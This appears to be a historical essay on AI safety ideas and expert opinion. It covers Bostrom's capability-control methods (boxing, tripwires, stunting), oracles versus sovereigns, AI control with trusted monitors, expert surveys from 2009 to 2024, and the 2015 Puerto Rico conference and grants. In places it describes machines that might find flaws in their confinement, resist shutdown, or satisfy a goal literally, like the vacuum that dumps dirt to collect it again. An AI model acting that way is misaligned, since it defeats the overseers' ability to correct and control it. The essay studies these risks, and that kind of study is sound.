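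"Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk" described value learning as the most reliable approach for machines that act freely, if someone could make it work. A machine modelled closely on the human mind seemed easier to build, but small departures from the model might produce values that most people would reject. The paper treated formal verification, mathematically proving that a program has a certain property, as the only way to be highly confident in a system. Even so, attackers had broken communication protocols that cryptographers had proved secure, because the proofs relied on assumptions that the working software did not meet.

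### Bostrom's eight methods

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contained a shorter catalogue, which appeared too late for the survey to take it properly into account. He began with two problems of trust. An investor who pays programmers to build a machine has to make sure that they serve his interests, and contracts and audits can help with that. The programmers have to make sure that the machine serves the programmers' interests. As Bostrom had argued in 2012, they cannot confirm this by watching the machine.

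The book divides the remaining options into capability control, which limits what the machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group, summarises four kinds of capability control. They are easiest to picture with a machine that designs medicines:

- Boxing would confine it to a sealed computer in the laboratory.
- Incentive methods would arrange its surroundings so that cooperation served its own goals, for example by paying it in rewards that it could not produce for itself.
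- Stunting would limit its abilities or its information, perhaps by giving it data on chemistry and nothing about the company that owns it.
- Tripwires would test it without its knowledge and shut it down if its behaviour, abilities or internal contents crossed a set boundary.

Stunting is hard to get right because a machine with too little information is useless, and a capable one can infer a great deal from a little. A tripwire only detects trouble, so its value depends on whether the shutdown works and whether developers then look for the cause instead of simply restarting the machine.

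EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists direct specification, domesticity, indirect normativity and augmentation. Direct specification means writing down the machine's goal or rules, as Asimov did, and it fails wherever its writers left something out. Domesticity means giving the machine modest ambitions. The medicine designer might aim only to produce a shortlist of compounds while disturbing the rest of the world as little as possible, but somebody would have to define "disturbing". Indirect normativity gives the machine a procedure for working out what it should value. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example, and its unanswered questions show how hard it is to write such a procedure.

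Augmentation starts with a mind that already has acceptable motives, such as a person's, and makes it more intelligent. This does not help engineers who build a machine from scratch. Human motives are also not obviously safe. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call this the "Safe Human Problem" and observe that thousands of years of law, education, religion and punishment have not produced reliably safe people.

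### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom also classified machines by how much they do on their own. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, and a sovereign pursues a broad goal without waiting for orders. Asked about malaria, an oracle might name a promising drug. A genie could make a million doses of it on command and stop. A sovereign with the goal of ending the disease would decide for itself whether to make drugs, drain swamps or try something nobody had thought of.

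Bostrom thought the distinction between a genie and a sovereign mattered less than it seems, because one misunderstood command can do enormous damage. An oracle is the easiest of these machines to confine, since it needs only a narrow channel for its answers, but it gives great power to whoever asks the questions.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that an oracle could be safe if it only made calculations and left all decisions to people. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that its owners would keep it that way. Trading programs already bought and sold within fractions of a second, so a firm that waited for human approval would lose to one that did not. People might also stop making decisions themselves without noticing. The survey cites a warning that following the recommendations of APACHE, a program that advised doctors, might become so customary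 that a doctor would find them hard to challenge. Both examples involve narrow software, so these pressures would exist long before superintelligence.

### Why limits on ability were temporary

Bostrom regarded capability control as a useful supplement during development, but not a permanent solution. Limiting a machine makes it less useful to its owners, so they always have a reason to relax the limits. The limits would also have to withstand a machine that is better than its builders at finding flaws in them. Good motives do not have this problem, because instrumental convergence would lead the machine to preserve them.

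The machine would keep bad motives too. Reason's review of the book, *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, explains that Bostrom therefore wanted developers to solve the problem before they switched the machine on.

*Superintelligence 13* adds that boxing, stunting and tripwires may only delay the problem, because somebody less careful can build an unlimited machine. It also suggests that this may be too pessimistic, since a limited machine might be almost as useful as an unlimited one, or at least help people reach a safer position from which to build the next. A political scientist commenting on the post found the whole discussion unrealistic because it kept using "we", as if rival states and competing security agencies would all take the same precautions.

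Other critics doubted that control would be difficult. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in the same post, expected engineers simply to reprogram any machine whose decisions people disliked. Engineers generally do this with current software, but his view assumes that they notice the fault in time and that the machine does not resist. Wiener and Omohundro had questioned these assumptions.

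### Differential technological development

If limits only gain time, their value depends on how people use it. Bostrom had earlier proposed that societies slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". In *Superintelligence* he called this differential technological development. The idea is that the order of inventions can matter even if all of them eventually arrive.

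As an invented example, suppose that engineered germs would have a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation unless a safe superintelligence already existed to guard against them, and that superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of destroying it. If superintelligence comes first, the total risk is 20 per cent. If the germs come first, the total is 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 per cent, because civilisation has to survive both. But if researchers used the delay to halve the risk from superintelligence, the total would fall to 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19 per cent, and it would be slightly better for the germs to come first.

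Applied to AI, the principle means that safety research should stay ahead of capability research. Sotala and Yampolskiy objected that nobody knows which research to speed up. Better computer networks might let a dangerous machine reach more computers, or they might be harder to attack. Some people wanted to postpone work on AGI until its philosophical problems had been solved. Others wanted to start at once, while computers were still weak enough to keep progress gradual. The principle cannot settle such cases without a forecast, and the two sides disagree about the forecast.

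### What became of the proposals

Value learning became a major research programme. The survey's "calculated indifference", which would make a machine indifferent to a particular event such as its own destruction, led towards later designs for safe shutdown. The idea of domesticity continued in research on preventing machines from causing side effects. Research on formal verification remained active, but nobody has produced the proof of safety that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted for a general system.

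Confinement and tripwires attracted new interest in the 2020s, when companies had capable models that they did not fully trust. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in California, helped establish the field of AI control, which studies how to get useful work from a model that may have bad aims. In one method, a weaker but trusted model checks a stronger model's output. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute had earlier proposed a chain of machines leading from people up to a superintelligence, in which each machine would monitor a slightly more capable one. Sotala and Yampolskiy were doubtful because the chain seemed to replace one hard problem with several.

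They had also dismissed limits on computer hardware, along with every other plan to give up the technology. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued that governments could regulate chips easily because so few factories make the most advanced ones. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China. Its motive was mainly military rivalry, but the policy also relied on the small number of factories.

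Researchers largely abandoned plans to program Kant's ethics into a machine, breed moral machines by artificial evolution, and write laws in a special machine language. Work on uploading human minds to computers, which the survey described as a possible way to gain time, fell far behind AI. Written rules returned in a different form when companies began training language models to follow stated principles. The models learn what the words mean from examples, so programmers do not have to define every term.

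The survey's forecast about oracles has held up well. The chatbots that became popular in 2022 mostly answered questions, and within three years their makers were selling versions that could browse the web and write and run programs. Yampolskiy came to doubt that any combination of safeguards would be enough. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he argued that nobody had shown advanced AI to be controllable and that evidence from several fields suggested it could not be controlled.

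## How progress in machine learning changed expert opinion, 2009–2016

Leading AI researchers contributed little to the catalogues of safeguards. When a group of them examined the danger from AI in 2009, they thought it remote and suggested telling the public so. About five years later, one of the group's two chairmen reported that many of his colleagues had begun to change their minds.

### The 2009 panel

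The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, set up its Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell chaired it. AAAI lists 25 members, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who later became two of the best-known critics of fears about superintelligence. After months of discussion by email and phone, 19 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had drawn up rules for recombinant DNA research in 1975.

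*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) described the work of three subgroups. One considered the pace of AI research and the fear of losing control of AI. Another discussed shorter-term challenges, including privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and the chance that criminals or hostile governments would build AI into computer viruses. The third, on ethics and law, asked who should be liable when a machine makes a costly decision on its own, and how people would respond to machines that display feelings they do not have.

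The panel reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion and was generally sceptical of it, of a coming Singularity, and of any large-scale loss of control. Horvitz and Selman contrasted the position of AI scientists with that of biologists in 1975, who had just learned to alter genes and had suspended some of their research. The two wrote that AI scientists openly called their own progress "somewhat disappointing". The panellists nevertheless agreed on the value of research into verifying the behaviour of complex programs, so that fewer would behave in ways their makers did not expect. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, to make its likelihood easier to estimate.

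Horvitz and Selman mentioned that scientists had reasons for feeling comfortable but did not state them. The clearest reason in their report is that progress was slow, and that reason would weaken if progress sped up.

Other researchers were just as doubtful at the time. The organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The organisers did not publish these figures, but *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) printed them.

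### ImageNet, Atari and Go

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its 2012 contest, programs learned from about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then had five guesses at the label of each new picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network that missed the right label on 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Other teams had mostly designed their programs' features by hand, such as edges and textures, whereas the Toronto network learned useful features during training. It ran on two graphics cards made for computer games.

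DeepMind, a London company, combined deep networks with reinforcement learning. In 2013 its researchers tested the method on seven games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The agent received only the screen image and the score. It outscored earlier methods on six games and an expert human player on three.

For every possible movement of the joystick, the network estimated how many points would follow. Nobody could supply the right answers, so the training program corrected each estimate by using the next one:

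target for a movement = points gained at once + 0.99 × best estimate for any movement on the next screen

Suppose moving the bat left gains nothing at once, but the network estimates that the best movement on the next screen is worth 10 points. The target for moving left is then 0.99 times 10, or 9.9. The factor of 0.99 makes a later point count for slightly less than an immediate one. If the network's estimate for moving left was 4, training adjusts its connections to bring that estimate closer to 9.9. Over millions of screens, the estimates for movements early in a rally come to reflect the points they make possible.

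In 2015, DeepMind published a larger test, on 49 games, in *Nature*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that the agent beat professional game testers on 47 per cent of the games but needed hundreds of hours of play. The agent had trouble with games such as *Frostbite* that require planning a series of smaller goals.

In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. Go has too many possible moves for a computer to search them as Deep Blue had searched chess. AlphaGo used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, and concentrated its search on the lines of play that looked best. It learned first from records of human games and then by playing against itself. Grace and colleagues cite estimates that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred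 million practice games and Lee about 50,000, a ratio of 2,000 to one.

Each of these programs did only one kind of task, and games provide a clear score, which most human work does not. But the same family of methods worked on photographs, console games and Go, which gave people who had found AI disappointing in 2009 a reason to reconsider.

### Selman's explanation

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that its members had seen no great urgency. Warnings about AI had come from outside the field, and researchers had thought them alarmist. He reported that sentiment had changed among "a good fraction of AI researchers", who had the impression that progress was accelerating dramatically.

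He thought the main cause was that machines had begun to see and hear. For half a century, researchers had written programs for reasoning, planning and search, assuming that something else would supply a description of the surroundings, but nothing could. In his view, Stanley, the robot car that a Stanford team raced in 2005, had driven around "blind". A household robot of that period might have had a good program for planning how to clear a table, but no way of telling which object on it was a cup. Once a network could pick out the cup, the planning program became useful. This would explain how progress in perception changed opinion about AI as a whole.

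Selman also credited faster computers, larger human-labelled datasets, and commercial investment on a scale new to the field. The main ideas behind neural networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power to work well. He admitted that nobody had predicted this, and many researchers had given up on neural networks. Their failure to predict it is a reason to be careful with expert forecasts, whether reassuring or alarming.

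He did not think machines were close to understanding everything they read. He borrowed an example from Etzioni, in which a large ball crashes through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam". A person knows at once that "it" means the table, but a program needs common sense to work that out.

Selman reported that more researchers now expected human-level AI, but they did not agree on what to do about it. The biologists at Asilomar had been able to contain risky experiments. AI researchers might agree to ban lethal drones, but they could hardly restrict the techniques behind them, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed to act on their own. Selman preferred to build safeguards into the systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour or a separate program to monitor the main one.

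His slides predate AlphaGo's victory, so that match cannot have caused the change he described. "A good fraction" is an impression rather than a measurement, and the slides come from the website of the Future of Life Institute, a charity that exists to reduce such risks. Surveys can be used to check his account.

### The survey of 2012–2013

Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in a conference on AGI, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited living authors in the field. They had organised or hosted both conferences. They asked respondents when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They also asked how good or bad the long-run effects would be if such a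 machine ever existed.

| Group | People asked | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 | 35% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 | 19% |
| 100 most cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 | 21% |
| All | 549 | 170 (31%) | 2040 | 31% |

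The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on people from the AGI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 replies. This also weakens the estimates of risk. On average, the conference respondents gave a 24 per cent probability to an "extremely bad" outcome, explained in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe, while the most cited authors gave 8 per cent. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the 2009 suggestion that scientists should reassure the public, although it comes from only 29 people.

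Researchers who thought the subject foolish may also have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, refused: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." To check for this, Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails urging 28 people who had not replied to do so, and received three more answers. Two came from highly cited authors, who expected the machines sooner than most of their group, but three answers are too few to show what the others thought.

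### The survey of 2016

Katja Grace and her colleagues avoided some of these problems in a survey of machine learning researchers. The team came from the Future of Humanity Institute, Yale University and AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The invitation offered payment and did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views would be no more likely than others to reply. Between 3 May and 28 June 2016, weeks after Lee's defeat, 352 (21 per cent) replied. On average, they had spent fewer years in the field and had fewer citations than those who did not reply, but Grace's team judged these differences small.

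Their definition of high-level machine intelligence was stricter: machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this an even chance within 45 years, or by 2061. Other respondents were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave an even chance within 122 years. Since occupations consist of tasks, a machine that could do every task could do every occupation, so the second forecast should not have been later than the first. The 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and that the wording of the question strongly influenced their answers. For machines that could do every task, the forecast was 30 years among respondents with first degrees from Asia and 74 years among those with first degrees from North America.

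The surveys provide no evidence that expected dates became earlier during the years of ImageNet and AlphaGo. The median was 2050 in a 2011 survey of 35 conference participants, most of Müller and Bostrom's groups gave dates close to that, and the 2016 forecast was later. The 2016 survey used a more demanding definition, so its later date does not show that researchers had become more doubtful.

In a 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 67 per cent of researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 10 per cent said it had been faster in the first. The median respondent had worked in the field for six years, so the second half of that career began in about 2013. This supports Selman's account, although people may remember recent advances better.

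Respondents' views on the intelligence explosion were closer to those of the 2009 panel. Half thought the argument for it was probably wrong, and 29 per cent thought it was probably right. Respondents were more receptive to an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a highly capable machine could be dangerous if people gave it the wrong objective. About 70 per cent said this problem was at least moderately important. But 63 per cent thought it was less valuable to work on at that time than other problems in the field, and about 8 per cent thought it was more valuable. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to put more emphasis on research to reduce the risks of AI, and 12 per cent wanted less.

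### Progress or publicity?

A rival explanation is that concern grew because of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the rich and famous people who took up its message. By spring 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had spoken publicly about the danger from AI, and Musk had begun funding research on it.

Müller and Bostrom surveyed the most cited authors in May 2013, more than a year before the book came out, and those authors already thought a bad outcome quite possible, so the book is probably not a complete explanation. Deep learning may not explain their answers either. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial. Perhaps a sizeable minority had been uneasy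 for decades and only later found it respectable to say so.

Good and Vinge had published their arguments long before 2009, and AAAI referred to both men when it described the panel's task, but the panel was not persuaded. *Superintelligence* made a more careful case, but in 2016 most machine learning researchers still did not think an intelligence explosion likely. Since this is one of the book's main themes, their views on it would probably have changed if the book's arguments had won them over. The book may have had more influence on how they responded to Russell, whose point about wrong objectives Bostrom also makes.

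Burden thinks the book and the success of deep learning together attracted talent and funding to the field. The two probably influenced different people. Visible progress better explains why researchers who had dismissed the subject began to listen, while the book and the donors help explain why some people started working on it and why they so often discussed superintelligence. How much each contributed is uncertain, because nobody asked the same researchers the same questions before and after 2012.

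### The dispute over urgency

Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) collected the views of people who, unlike Musk, Hawking and Gates, were AI researchers. Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected that the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy". A chess program can beat every human player without ever deciding to do anything except play chess. The usual reply, which Sotala and Yampolskiy had made about oracles, is that owners have commercial reasons to give their programs more freedom.

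Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that researchers could not usefully work on a problem so far ahead of the technology. Russell later replied that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. Russell's comparison, unlike Ng's, assumes that people are already working towards the technology that would cause the problem. Companies were spending heavily to build more general machines, which favours Russell, but Ng could still reply that nobody knew enough about those machines to prepare for them.

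In March 2016 AAAI sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it had honoured for long and significant contributions to AI. He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought it would arrive. *Etzioni 2016 survey* (AI Impacts, 2019) reports that of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September as evidence that few experts believed AI to be a threat to humanity.

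In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist and one of Grace's co-authors, objected that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the unworried. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by that reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was near, and he even thought the dates in his own survey were too early.

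They added that Etzioni's figures agreed with Bostrom's. The most cited authors had given a 50 per cent chance of merely human-level machines by 2050, so most experts would naturally place superintelligence more than 25 years away. More than half of those authors had also put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 15 per cent or higher, though these figures again came from only 29 people.

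Dafoe and Russell also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about his own subject, but not how often this happens, because people seldom retell the cases in which the sceptic was right.

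Dafoe and Russell had the better argument about the poll, because a question about when superintelligence will arrive cannot show how many people think it is dangerous. The answers are, however, evidence against its arrival within a decade or two. In a response dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work but maintained that claims about risk should rest on data.

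### Cegłowski's objections

Maciej Cegłowski, the programmer behind the bookmarking site Pinboard, attacked the whole idea in a talk in Zagreb, *The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), four days before Etzioni's response. He separated objections to the argument from objections to how believing it affects people.

One of Cegłowski's objections to the argument drew on the recent successes of machine learning, which he said came from training fairly simple networks on enormous amounts of data, not from programs that rewrote themselves. He said a trained network is hard to understand and has no obvious part that it could adjust to become cleverer without training on more data. He also doubted that intelligence brings ambition, and gave the example of the cleverest person he had ever met, a roommate who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. And he thought that Bostrom's supporters treated intelligence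 as a property of single minds when it depends on a whole civilisation. If Intel's best chip designers were alone on a desert island, he said, it would be centuries before they could make a chip.

Cegłowski was right about the networks of 2016, and this is evidence against the idea that a program could make itself highly intelligent over a weekend by editing its own code. It is weaker evidence against the idea that a program could improve AI by doing the work of AI researchers, because such a program could design new networks, gather data and run the training. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research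 abilities for their own use. A sample of 25 cannot represent a profession, but most of those interviewed took seriously a possibility that the 2009 panel had doubted.

The example of the idle roommate shows that an intelligent mind need not be ambitious, which fits Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but customers will not pay for idle machines. The desert island example is a better objection to the idea of a sudden takeover by a single machine, although a machine connected to the internet would not be isolated.

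Cegłowski also criticized the believers, comparing their views to a religion with its own god and apocalypse. He accused technology executives of "AI cosplay", meaning that they imitated the power-hungry machine they claimed to fear. Meanwhile, he argued, the industry was building a system of mass surveillance and neglecting the ways people could use machine learning to exploit each other.

These complaints could all be fair even if superintelligence were dangerous, because people's character is weak evidence about whether their beliefs are true. Cegłowski began with the physicists at Los Alamos, who had calculated whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. He pointed out that they understood nuclear reactions well, whereas nobody understands minds that well. He took this as a reason to distrust elaborate predictions, but a safety researcher could take it as a reason to do more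 research.

### Opinion since 2016

Ng has remained sceptical. In 2023 he said he struggled to see how AI could pose a meaningful risk of human extinction, and in 2024 he publicly opposed a California bill on the safety of large models. In 2020 Etzioni suggested watching for warning signs of human-level AI, such as fully self-driving cars, which he thought had not yet appeared. In 2024 he started an organisation to detect political deepfakes, the kind of misuse that the 2009 panel had asked researchers to prepare for.

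AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, researchers in the 2016 survey saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, just after chatbots became popular. This is better evidence for Selman's explanation than the surveys of his own time, because the definition stayed the same while the technology visibly improved. But publicity about the danger also increased sharply in 2023, so the effects of progress and publicity are still hard to separate.

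The median estimate of the probability of human extinction, or of an equally severe and permanent loss of human power, also rose, from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024. Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. The organisation wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, about 10 per cent, of which it analysed 1,580. Portfolio reports that the sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts drew its names. Wording still affected the answers, with a date of 2098 instead of 2042 when the question concerned the automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects and the selection of respondents among the main weaknesses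 of expert surveys.

Surveys can also give different impressions of how concerned AI researchers are, depending on the question. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) describes a University College London team that approached more than 4,000 researchers and concluded that, on the whole, they were not concerned about an existential threat. A researcher might, without contradiction, put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still name misinformation or surveillance as the greater worry. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that, when a survey asked what to do, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI.

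## Conferences, money and research groups, 2015–2016

At the end of 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI did almost all the research that people called AI safety, so a computer scientist who shared Stuart Russell's worry about machines with the wrong objective had few places to work on it. Two years later, more than 50 organisations had programmes in the field, and yearly spending had nearly quadrupled. Much of that growth goes back to a conference in January 2015.

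### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, whose president was the physicist Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held the conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists among the organisers three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel. The caption of the group photograph names about 80 people. Attendees included Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Vinge, Elon Musk, the economist Robin Hanson, Google's chief lawyer, and Ilya Sutskever, a member of the team that won the 2012 ImageNet contest.

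Most of the programme dealt with jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. One session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", had talks by Bostrom, Musk, Selman (who reported the change of mood among his colleagues) and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who helped pay for the conference. Vinge, whose ideas the 2009 panel had doubted, joined the discussion in San Juan, along with Yudkowsky and DeepMind's Shane Legg.

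The organisers barred journalists and didn't let anyone share a speaker's remarks without permission. These rules may have helped people from rival companies talk freely, but they also left little evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. The visible results were an open letter and a large donation.

On 12 January the institute published the four-paragraph letter, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. Tegmark wanted wording that people on both sides of the argument about superintelligence could accept. Both sides signed, including Oren Etzioni, who thought the press was maligning his field, and Stephen Hawking, who had said that AI could end the human race. The letter eventually had more than 8,000 signatories. Because the wording was broad, a signature is weak evidence that someone feared superintelligence, but the signatures show that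 asking for safety research had become respectable.

Within days Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. He said that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed. Musk had warned about AI before the conference, so the letter probably affected the timing and form of his gift more than his opinion. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which Musk advised, had helped to organise the conference. CSER (2015) welcomed his gift and wrote that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to economics, law, ethics and policy.

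### Verification, validity, security and control

The letter came with a longer document that explained what the research might be. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the computer science into four questions. (Daniel Dewey was the Oxford researcher who had designed the value learner.)

Verification means proving that a system does what its specification requires. The document's example is seL4, an operating system kernel. A kernel is the core program that controls how other programs use the machine. The developers of seL4 wrote an exact specification and checked the kernel against it mathematically, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations.

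A system that learns is much harder to verify, because its behaviour depends on data and its designers only partly know the surroundings it will work in. Learning theory does offer statistical guarantees, but Russell and colleagues warned that they need impractically large samples. As a rough illustration, suppose engineers want to be 95 per cent confident that a car's braking program fails less than once in a million emergencies. They need about three million independent tests without a failure, because a program that failed exactly once in a million would pass that many with a probability of

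0.999999^3,000,000 ≈ 0.05

Even then, the guarantee holds only if real emergencies resemble the tests.

Validity concerns whether engineers built the right system. A proof about a machine has the form "if the surroundings meet these assumptions, the behaviour will meet these requirements", and even a correct proof may not ensure good results, for two reasons. First, the assumptions may be false. A delivery robot that provably stops for every obstacle its camera detects may still hit a glass door that the camera misses. Second, the requirement may be wrong. A textbook by Russell and Norvig describes a robot vacuum cleaner that tips out its dust to collect it again. Engineers could prove that such a machine collects as much dirt as possible, but the floor would be no cleaner, because the requirement was about the dirt collected and not the state of the floor. Nobody can prove in general that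 a requirement is the right one, since there is no formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

Security means protecting the system from people who try to manipulate it. Russell and colleagues mentioned Heartbleed, a bug in widely used encryption software that let attackers read private data from a server's memory. They thought that designing hardware and software together, as in a project of the American defence research agency DARPA, could prevent many such flaws, though not all.

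Control concerns whether people can still correct a system that turns out to be wrong. One test case was a self-driving car that hands the wheel back to its driver. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 150 metres in five seconds. If a driver who has been reading needs five seconds to understand what is happening on the road, the car must detect, at least 150 metres before the danger, that it needs help.

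The document then applied the same headings to much more capable machines. Verification came to include proofs about programs that rewrite themselves, security included ways to contain untrusted machines, and control included designing machines that would not resist being switched off. An engineer with no interest in superintelligence could work on the first list and a MIRI researcher on the second, under the same four headings. The document also listed questions for lawyers and economists. If self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, for instance, their makers might face lawsuits over the 20,000 that remained.

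Russell and colleagues justified the long-term work by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. The comparison answers the objection that superintelligence is unlikely, but not Andrew Ng's actual objection, which was that research on a machine far in the future may turn out to be useless. An insurer has promised to pay if there is a fire, while the research has no guaranteed benefit even if superintelligence arrives.

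### The grants

The institute invited proposals soon after Musk's gift. It aimed to allocate $6 million of his money, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. In March, Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that the institute had received about 300 applications for a total of about $100 million, and that reviewers had invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals.

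On about 1 July the institute named 37 winning teams, to which it planned to give about $7 million. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and the planned grants covered about 7% of the money requested. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the money came from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that grew out of GiveWell. A later page, the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives a total of $6.5 million, possibly because the earlier figure was only a plan.

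Three of the winning teams wanted machines to learn what people prefer by watching them. Thomas Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, proposed programs that detect situations their designers did not expect, and then act cautiously or ask for help. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon worked on getting robots to explain their decisions, and Heather Roff studied what "meaningful human control" of a weapon would require. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy and policy that Oxford would share with Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that it would make the Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest research institute working on the subject.

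Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) explains that it did so partly to help choose the projects. Dario Amodei, an Open Philanthropy adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals that would probably otherwise have been rejected in the first round. Ten advanced, and four of those won grants. Without Open Philanthropy's money, about eight of the 37 winning proposals would have missed the funding cutoff, although the institute might have kept some of them by cutting other budgets.

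After a year and a half, the institute counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended, which are measures of activity. Open Philanthropy had become more worried that some researchers were applying the AI safety label to work they would have done anyway. Many projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy estimated would not pay for one graduate student. Such small grants may have encouraged relabelling, because it is easier to add a safety chapter to an existing project for that sum than to start a new one.

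The indirect effects may have mattered more. An official at the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of computer science, contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter. Russell then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. A line in such a call can reach laboratories that would never have applied to a charity worried about extinction, but nobody has measured how many it reached.

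### Spending and staff

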